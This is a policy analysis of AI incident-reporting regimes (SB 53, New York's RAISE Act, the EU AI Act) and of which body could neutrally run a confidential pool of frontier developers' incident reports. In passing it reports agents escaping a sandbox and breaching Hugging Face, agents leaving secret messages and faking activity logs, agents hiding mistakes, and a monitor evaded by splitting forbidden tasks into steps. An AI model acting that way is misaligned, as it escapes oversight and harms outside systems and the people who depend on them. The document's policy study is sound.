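A willing company can report faster than the law requires. Anthropic published its three cases within a week of finding them, without first having to decide whether they met a legal definition. California's reporting law allows 15 days. But a 15-day duty that covered Google's cases would have required the company to report them to an authority by mid-August, about five weeks before it disclosed them.

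The main argument against relying on voluntary reports is that outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents has had none. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that this did not mean Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had none. Meta and Google both disclosed cases within two months. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters in September linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

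Companies can also refuse to join. The Federal Railroad Administration copied NASA's confidential aviation reporting system for US railways and had NASA run it. Only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Absences would do more harm to a pool of frontier developers. If two of the five companies with CAISSI testing agreements stayed out, the other three could identify each other's data in the results much more easily.

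### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim chose nine US industries with robust incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified the industries from earlier articles and used the research literature to build a framework of seven design choices, such as who receives reports and whether the law requires them. They then used the framework to classify selected reporting systems from each industry. This method can show which design choices usually go together, but not that any of them reduces accidents, because the study chose industries with well-established reporting and did not compare costs with benefits.

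Regulators usually run the compulsory reporting systems, while agencies without regulatory power usually run systems meant for learning. Wei and Heim suggest that agencies without regulatory power may hear more because they can't punish the company that reports and have less to lose from bad news. A regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that suggest it has been doing its job badly.

Compulsory systems mostly cover severe harm, and they do bring in reports. One analysis found that 90 per cent of the reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices come from manufacturers, which are legally required to submit them. A duty to report can also change behaviour. Laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

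The effect of a duty to report depends largely on where the law sets the threshold. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this gap. Carmakers exploited vague rules on safety defects by denying that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for those same problems. A developer could likewise deny that an agent's escape from a test concerned safety if it injured no one.

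Near-miss systems in these industries tend to be voluntary, though Wei and Heim say they could be compulsory. They report a consensus in the literature that nobody should punish a company or person for reporting a near miss, since a near miss does no harm. They also doubt that NASA's system is the right model for AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

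Several parties may each know part of what happened in an incident. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the FAA's reports of aircraft striking wildlife, and added information to another 7 per cent that came from other sources. In AI, testing firms and victims could also file reports or add to those filed by others. But separate reporting channels can also create more paperwork. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

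### Reporting to government and rivals together

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme that could start without a law. Developers would report to government bodies, to each other and to independent experts, but each group would receive different information.

Only the government would learn how a company trains its models, what it plans to train next and where customers use its products. The government could therefore look for a link between a failure and a training choice, which AISI often can't do now. Other developers and the experts would receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. An incident report sent to a rival would describe what went wrong but leave out the model's design, training data and computing power.

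Kolt and colleagues would encourage developers to join by sharing information only with companies that contribute it. Companies could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Developers could receive reports without the supplier's name, but trusted government bodies would know it. The proposal names the US and UK institutes among the possible recipients.

The rule that only contributors receive information works well for benchmarks but badly for urgent warnings, because a company that refuses to join can still run an unsafe test that harms outsiders. An intermediary could reserve detailed findings for members and send short warnings to everyone. It would also need to limit what developers receive from each other. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing pre-release test results, the kind of exchange most likely to cause antitrust problems.

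If voluntary reporting proved insufficient, legislators could add penalties for false reports, funding for the agencies that analyse reports, and safe harbors from legal liability. However, Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers forced to disclose their safety tests might run less rigorous ones.

### The laws that already compel reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

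- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

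A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

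Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. Wei and Heim favour this approach for severe incidents, because the government gets an early warning and the company gets time to investigate.

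The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, which protects developers more clearly than when they write to CAISI, but investigators can still get them. The emergency office or the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The attorney general can also seek penalties from large developers that fail to report.

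The office's anonymised annual report, first due on 1 January 2027, comes close to the last step of a trusted intermediary's work. But it goes to the legislature and the governor, and the law doesn't require it to explain causes or advise other developers. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that large developers' quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, also filed under the law, could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

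New York's RAISE Act takes effect the day California's first annual report is due. Its definition of a reportable incident appears to follow California's closely, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours. According to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an office called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law. They argue that the act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make filing less burdensome. They also object to using training compute to decide which models the law covers. A smaller model can still do damage if it has enough autonomy and access to tools.

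The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act.

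| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk | Apparently much the same as in California | Serious harm, including some cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with DIGIT monitoring incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
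| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Do lessons return to industry? | Only through an anonymised annual report | No clear arrangement | Developers have no duty to share them routinely |

### How the laws handled the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, but this did not lead to a compulsory report in California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It is unclear whether OpenAI thought EU law required this or did it voluntarily.

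California's law excludes safety tests only in its part about deception, and only if they are designed to elicit deception. KQED partly attributed California's result to this exclusion, saying it covered the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The more obvious obstacle was the lack of deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

The part about deception might still have applied. In late August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like an attempt to get around monitoring, but to be reportable it would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow testified before METR's report came out. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable",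 but that doesn't settle whether faked logs would be. If regulators and developers can reasonably disagree about the most famous incident of the year, the definition is too unclear for a cautious company to rely on, and it gives an evasive company room to avoid reporting.

A report to the state would also have contained much less than investigators learned through voluntary access. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. But Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators could explain a good deal about the agents, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded.

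### Changes proposed since the breach

In its September brief, GovAI made seven recommendations for state and EU reporting rules:

1. Make near misses reportable by law.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify which agent was responsible for an action.
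5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure lessons reach the whole industry.

The second recommendation would have made the biggest difference in 2026, because most of the known incidents happened in tests. The fourth might have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. The fifth matters because investigators can't examine logs a company has deleted.

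The first is harder to support in full. The Frontier Model Forum is probably right to object to such a duty, even though its members would benefit from lighter rules. Legislators could limit the duty to cases where an agent reached a system outside the developer's control, or came within one step of it, and leave smaller failures to a voluntary pool. The seventh recommendation is closest to the work of an intermediary. Someone would have to analyse the reports before any lessons could reach the industry.

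Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported on 24 August that OpenAI had asked California to toughen a law the company once opposed. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. These are proposals for legislation, as Varona (2026) notes in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, so SB 53's threshold remains in force for now.

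Federal legislation is possible after November's elections. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI policy, sees signs that large majorities in both houses of the new Congress might support requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. He is less sure of this than of support for protecting models from theft. A bill would need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Congress would also be a poor recipient for the details companies most want to keep private, because a committee can publish what it receives.

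### Britain's debate about statutory powers

The British debate has mostly been about access to models, not incident reports. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but said legislation could eventually play a part, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In August, eWeek presented this as the government's position after the summer's incidents. But Narayan spoke eight days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so his evidence doesn't show how the incidents affected the government's thinking.

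On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. It praised AISI's technical ability but said that AISI relied on companies' cooperation and was not connected to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). That is a gap from a regulator's point of view, but some distance from enforcement is useful to an intermediary that wants companies to admit mistakes. Giving the enforcement powers to a separate regulator could preserve that distance.

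On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models, and ministers had apparently not introduced one by late November.

Compulsory access to models would help AISI most with companies that have no agreement with it, such as Meta. AISI would get those companies' internal records only if they had a separate duty to report them or chose to share them.

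### Can one body compel reports and keep companies' trust?

The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas when it investigates an accident, yet some companies still cooperate willingly. It doesn't regulate airlines. Wei and Heim note that it lets outside parties take part in investigations, and that companies have a reason to join because they gain access to information. However, the board names the companies involved and publishes its findings, so its subpoena power is not a way to collect anonymous reports.

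A subpoena also wouldn't help much with near misses, because an investigator can't ask for records of an event that only the developer knows about.

Aviation separates compulsory accident reports from the voluntary ones that go to NASA's system and ASIAS. AI could do the same, with a regulator receiving short compulsory notices of serious incidents and an institute without power to punish receiving detailed voluntary reports, mostly of near misses. CAISI and AISI are better suited to receiving the voluntary reports because neither is a regulator.

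California's law already allows the state to send incident reports to the federal government, so CAISSI could add them to a pool. But if CAISSI could send voluntary reports back to California's attorney general, developers would soon treat the two channels as one and tell CAISSI only what the law required. Legislation would have to prohibit this sharing, since a promise between two agencies would not outlast the people who made it.

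Another provision of SB 53 could blur the separation. The emergency office may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard. The October guidance from CAISSI and its partner agencies might not qualify, partly because its published summaries give no fixed deadline for reports to CAISSI. If a later version did qualify, some developers' voluntary reports to CAISSI would become compulsory.

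Companies could also abuse the separation by reporting a serious incident only to the confidential pool and claiming that they had reported it. A law could prevent this by stating that a voluntary report never satisfies a compulsory duty. Cases near the threshold for compulsory reporting would still be difficult because the developer would have to choose a channel before it understood what had happened. It could send the regulator a two-line notice immediately and give the intermediary a full account later, if that account had legal protection.

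A voluntary pool would lack data from companies that stayed out. Legislators could partly fix this by requiring every large developer to report a few figures regularly, such as its number of agent runs and control incidents, while leaving detailed accounts voluntary. The figures would give an intermediary the totals it needs to calculate rates and would reveal less about individual mistakes than a full report. A developer could still keep its incident count low by not looking for incidents, so an independent auditor would have to check how thoroughly each company had searched its logs.

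## Who is neutral enough to run it?

No existing body is neutral enough to run a pool of frontier developers' incident reports on its own. CAISI and AISI understand the technology, but both are part of governments that have other business with the developers. Industry groups belong to the developers. The best available arrangement is for an institute to pay for the pool and a separate non-profit to hold the data.

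An operator is neutral enough if a developer can hand over an embarrassing report without expecting the operator to use it against the company or to help a rival. That takes five things:

- **No enforcement role.** The operator can't punish a company or hold up its products, and doesn't pass identifiable reports to anyone who can.
- **No commercial stake.** It gains nothing if one developer looks safer than another.
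- **Stable leadership.** A promise of confidentiality is worth little if the person who made it may be gone in a few months.
- **Technical skill.** Its analysts can tell a dangerous agent from a badly built test.
- **Protection from political direction.** No official can order it to open a file, drop a finding or favour a company.

### What the rules for research centres require

US law already has a form for organisations in MITRE's position, called the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An agency sponsors such a centre to do long-term work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well. Under federal purchasing rules (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*), the centre gets more access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, than a normal contractor does. In return it must operate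 in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

An organisational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. A company that sells software for monitoring AI agents would have this conflict if it also read developers' reports of monitoring failures, because it would know which customers to approach and what to offer them.

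Under the rules, the government also does not intend a centre to use its privileged information or facilities to compete with private companies. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewritten version of the rules, prohibits such competition. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements*, a centre can't bid against other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC.

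However, this ban on bidding need not apply to the centre's parent organisation or its sister companies. MITRE runs six of the country's 42 centres (MITRE, 2025) and also does other work. A contract for an AI pool would therefore need to specify which MITRE employees could see developers' reports. MITRE claims that companies can trust such centres with proprietary information without fearing that a competitor will benefit. It is advertising its own services, but its record with airline data supports the claim.

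The rules offer much less protection against the government. A sponsor might argue that the centre's "affairs" include the raw reports it holds. In aviation, MITRE's separate agreements with airlines deal with this problem, and developers would need similar ones. The sponsoring agreement lasts no more than five years at a time. Before renewing it, the agency reviews whether it still needs the centre and whether the centre has stayed objective and independent. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue.

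Funding is also a weak point. MITRE runs the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. Although security teams around the world relied on the catalogue, MITRE's contract came within hours of expiring in April 2025 before CISA extended it.

### CAISSI's independence

CAISI can't punish developers and sells nothing, so it meets the first two conditions better than most candidates. But its parent, the Commerce Department, also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips and other technology. CAISI's leadership and its relationship with the White House are more serious problems.

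The center has had no permanent director for months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. A developer that negotiated confidentiality terms in the spring could have dealt with three directors by the autumn.

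The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

According to an earlier report, the administration planned a more formal change, moving three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters relayed the report from The Information on 12 October (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House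 makes its AI decisions.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and they differ on whether the arrangement is informal. But they agree on the direction of the change, and their account is more credible because one of The Information's sources was defending the change. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement instead described the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that President Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. By early December the administration did not appear to have published a formal reporting line or named a permanent director.

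Stan reports that Cairncross and Jay Clayton run the working group on the White House Accord. So Cairncross, who helps manage the center, also follows up on the safety promises that developers made to the president. If a developer told CAISSI about a gap in its monitoring, the developer's lawyers would have to assume that Cairncross could hear of it.

The Associated Press reports an argument that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, because it would work closer to the president. The center needs money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that it struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

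Kratsios wants talented people to join for "tours of duty". That would bring in skill but make neutrality harder, because a tester who expects to return to a developer has a reason to play down its incidents and will remember what its rivals reported. Staff who work with the pooled data would need a waiting period before they could join a contributor.

The center has also suddenly stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still helped write the incident guidance in October. An intermediary doesn't have to publish everything, as ASIAS shows, but it does have to return findings to its contributors, even findings that are inconvenient for the government. Nobody has publicly explained who stopped the center's reports or why.

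Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Developers fear that officials will use the findings against them. A rule that bars political appointees from seeing identifiable reports or deciding which findings the center releases would help with both concerns.

A bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would give the center a legal basis and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the center's purpose, but it wouldn't by itself stop the White House from directing the staff. Congress could add a fixed term for the director and a ban on sharing identifiable reports with the White House.

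### AISI's conflicts of role

AISI has had steadier support, but its parent department has two jobs that can conflict. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has to both study the dangers of AI and attract AI companies to Britain. Its memoranda on "AI opportunities" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between them cover investment and the use of the companies' products in public services, as well as security research.

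A minister who wants a company to open a larger office in London has a reason to dislike a damaging finding about it. Developers without a memorandum, such as Meta and xAI, may also wonder whether the department's partners get gentler treatment. There is no public evidence that investment talks have changed an AISI finding. When its own test went wrong in July 2026, AISI named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both partners.

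AISI's senior staff are also close to the centre of government. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director that year, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. These appointments brought expertise and influence, but they also make it hard to assure developers that information they share with AISI will stay there.

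AISI's ties to the security services help its staff know how to handle secrets, but an unrepaired weakness is useful to a spy. GCHQ has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw it has found or keep the flaw for intelligence work. A developer that reported a working jailbreak to AISI might reasonably ask whether anyone could make the same choice about its model. The NSA, which receives reports under the US guidance, has a similar conflict. Both governments could reduce this conflict by promising in writing to use information about weaknesses from the pool only for repairs.

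### Judging a model and hearing its maker's secrets

Both institutes test developers' models and might also receive the same companies' reports of their own safety failures. Suppose a developer tells AISI that its monitor misses agents that split a forbidden task into small steps. Three months later, AISI tests the developer's next model. If the testers use what they know, the company that reported the fault may get a worse published result than a rival that has the same fault but stayed silent. If they ignore it, they may overlook a danger they have good reason to expect.

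After either choice, other developers would probably keep reporting faults they had already fixed and say less about the rest. The problem gets worse when the results affect sales, for example because government departments consult them before buying a model.

Supporters of giving the institutes the job can reply that the people who test models understand the data best. Incident reports from AI companies are hard to interpret. After the July test, AISI's staff could trace part of the trouble to their own setup. An analyst without experience of such tests might have counted 19 separate failures.

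INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, is also a precedent for combining the two roles. It inspects and rates power plants and receives confidential reports from their operators. But INPO keeps its ratings from the public, while AISI often names the models it tests. Nuclear companies also compete much less fiercely than AI developers.

The institutes' technical skill is a strong reason to use their experts, but not to give the institutes custody of the reports. A separate operator could borrow evaluators for a particular study and bar them from testing the contributors' models for an agreed period. It could also show them records without company names when they only need to interpret an agent's behaviour. Lending evaluators on these terms would be a burden for CAISSI, which has few testers to spare.

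### Candidates outside the institutes

The Frontier Model Forum could probably start soonest, because six large developers already share information under its agreement. It has no power to punish anyone, and no politician directs it. However, its members fund it and would be the subjects of its reports. Its staff could hide a member's name from the other members, but an outsider such as xAI would still have to trust an organisation of competitors with its secrets. The Forum would be more convincing as a contributor to a pool run by someone else.

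Industry could also get a body with more formal powers. The administration's plans may allow developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It is unclear whether the idea has gone any further. Finance has such an organisation in FINRA, which writes rules for US brokers and fines those who break them. A similar body for AI could raise standards, but developers would have reason not to report their mistakes to an organisation that could fine them.

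External auditors are closer to being in place. The companies that signed the Accord are due to hire them by the end of 2026 and to announce controls to keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors could confirm that a developer has searched its logs properly. But each developer pays its own auditor and could replace it, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to keep the developer happy.

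#### Independent investigators

METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that studied the Hugging Face breach, are further from both government and industry. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it has used their computing credits. Redwood has published joint research with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field, and OpenAI evidently accepted them.

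METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can learn when a company opens its records. Its findings about secret messages and faked activity logs gave other developers something specific to look for in their own systems. Because the findings were public, developers could use them without belonging to any group.

But OpenAI limited how far back the investigators could look and kept its safeguards out of the review. Other developers therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved but little about which precautions had failed. Another company would most need to compare those precautions with its own.

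Each such investigation also starts with a new negotiation, usually after an incident has become public. A pool needs standing terms that apply equally to every contributor and cover near misses that only the contributor has noticed. The pool's operator could still hire METR or Redwood to examine the most serious cases, with the scope written into every developer's contract beforehand.

#### Existing and planned sharing schemes

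MITRE already runs a scheme that resembles the proposed pool, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched in October 2024 with more than 15 partner organisations, including Microsoft. Companies report incidents to MITRE, which shares protected and anonymised data among the contributors. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, so it is better suited to attacks, such as someone tricking a bank's chatbot, than to failures such as a developer's own agent breaking out of a test. It is unclear how many reports MITRE has received or whether any frontier developer besides Microsoft takes part.

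The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have such centres, through which members warn one another about cyberattacks, in some cases anonymously. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one, together with CAISI and the national cyber director's office. It would mainly spread warnings about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. That would help the companies that agents might attack, but it wouldn't give developers a private place to compare their own mistakes. It is unclear how far the department has got with setting it up.

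The candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Candidate | No enforcement role | No commercial stake | Stable leadership | Technical skill | Free of political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes, but its department has one | Yes | No | Yes, with few staff | No |
| AISI | Yes | Yes, but its department seeks investment | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through its members | Yes |
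| METR and Redwood | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Proven with safety data, less so with frontier agents | Partly, since it relies on federal money |
| Planned information-sharing center | Depends on its design | Depends on its design | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely |

METR and Redwood do well in the table, but neither has run a permanent data service for competing companies. MITRE has run one since 2007.

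### Dividing the work

In a divided design, the institute sponsors the pool and a non-profit operates it. This is how the FAA and MITRE share the work in aviation. For AI it could work like this:

1. Every developer signs the same agreement with the non-profit. It keeps ownership of its data, and the agreement lists what the operator may do with them.
2. The developer sends its report to the non-profit alone. The institute never receives a copy with the company's name on it.
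3. The operator's analysts ask follow-up questions, link reports of the same fault and then remove identifying details.
4. A board with members from the developers, the institute and outside organisations approves larger studies. The operator can send urgent warnings without waiting for the board.
5. The institute gets the same findings as the developers. It can then look for the fault in any model it tests.

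The last step eases the conflict between evaluating companies' models and receiving their confidential reports. AISI could add a test for agents that split up forbidden tasks and run it on every company's model without knowing which developer had reported the problem, so reporting it would not single a developer out.

The institute would give up the ability to ask the developer about the incident directly, and it might spend weeks rediscovering a detail that the operator already knew. The agreement would also need an exception for emergencies. If a report showed that an agent still had access to a hospital's systems, the operator would have to tell the authorities and the hospital, even if that identified the company.

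Keeping reports outside the government should also make them harder to obtain through public records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that federal grant funding alone did not turn private researchers' data into agency records. The agency would have had to obtain the data first. UK law offers less protection, because a public authority's duty to disclose also covers information that another organisation holds on its behalf. A contract with AISI would have to make clear that the operator held the reports for the developers.

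A non-profit operator isn't automatically independent of the institute that funds it, because the institute could threaten to end the funding unless the operator handed over the names. Payment several years in advance would reduce that risk, as would a clause requiring the operator to return or destroy the raw reports if the institute changed the terms. Developers could also pay part of the cost through equal fees, although a fee that seemed small to Google might keep a start-up out.

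### Could NIST's cybersecurity centre run the pool?

NIST already sponsors an FFRDC, so it might not need to create an operator. According to NIST, it chose MITRE in 2014 to run the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, NIST's first such centre, with initial tasks worth $29 million. MITRE (2024) announced that the contract had been renewed through 2029. CAISI is part of NIST, so the same agency would sponsor both the pool and the centre.

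The centre could probably run part of the pool under its present remit. An agency can give an FFRDC only work that fits the FFRDC's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. NIST proposed the centre to speed up the adoption of integrated cybersecurity tools through cooperation between government and industry (*Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center*, 2013). MITRE (2025) lists AI among the technologies whose changes can create weaknesses in computer systems.

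Reports of agents entering other organisations' systems would fit that description well, as would stolen models and many jailbreaks. It would be hard to justify including reports of agents that invented data or hid their mistakes, as OpenAI's agents did in some of the incidents it disclosed in September. Test results on biological weapons would be outside the remit on almost any reading.

NIST could widen the remit, but the rules set several conditions for changing a centre's basic purpose. It would have to:

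- check that no existing alternative could do the work effectively
- invite public comment at least 90 days before acting on the contract, unless a law required the change
- make sure the government had enough expertise to judge the centre's work
- notify the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- get the approval of the head of the sponsoring agency.

The public notice would give developers a chance to object to the terms before sharing anything. It would also make the change known to the officials from whom the pool needs some independence. Kratsios runs the office that NIST would have to notify, although the rules don't require his consent.

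Developers couldn't hire the centre directly. According to NIST's *Strengthening Public Sector Cybersecurity*, it may work for its sponsor, other federal agencies, state and municipal governments, and non-profits. NIST reviews each request for feasibility and fit with the centre's mission. The Frontier Model Forum might qualify as a customer because it is a non-profit, but its members don't. Foreign governments aren't on the list, so AISI would probably need CAISSI to commission any joint project.

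NIST also has a separate agreement with MITRE for new AI centres, one of which will work on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to MITRE. NIST's acting director described the wider goal as removing "barriers to American AI innovation". A similar agreement might let NIST set up a broader pool without changing the cybersecurity centre's purpose. But developers would need to check that the conflict-of-interest rules for an FFRDC still applied, since those rules are the main legal reason to trust this kind of operator.

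They would also want to know about MITRE's other customers, since it runs centres for the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security (MITRE, 2025). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the Super Intelligence Force's own reporting system. The agreement would have to bar MITRE staff who work for those departments from seeing the pool's raw reports.

AISI has no ready-made equivalent of an American federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). It could hire a British university or charity and write the FFRDC rules on conflicts of interest, outside work and privileged data into the contract. It would also have to add stronger limits on what the sponsor may see, because the FFRDC rules leave those to separate agreements.
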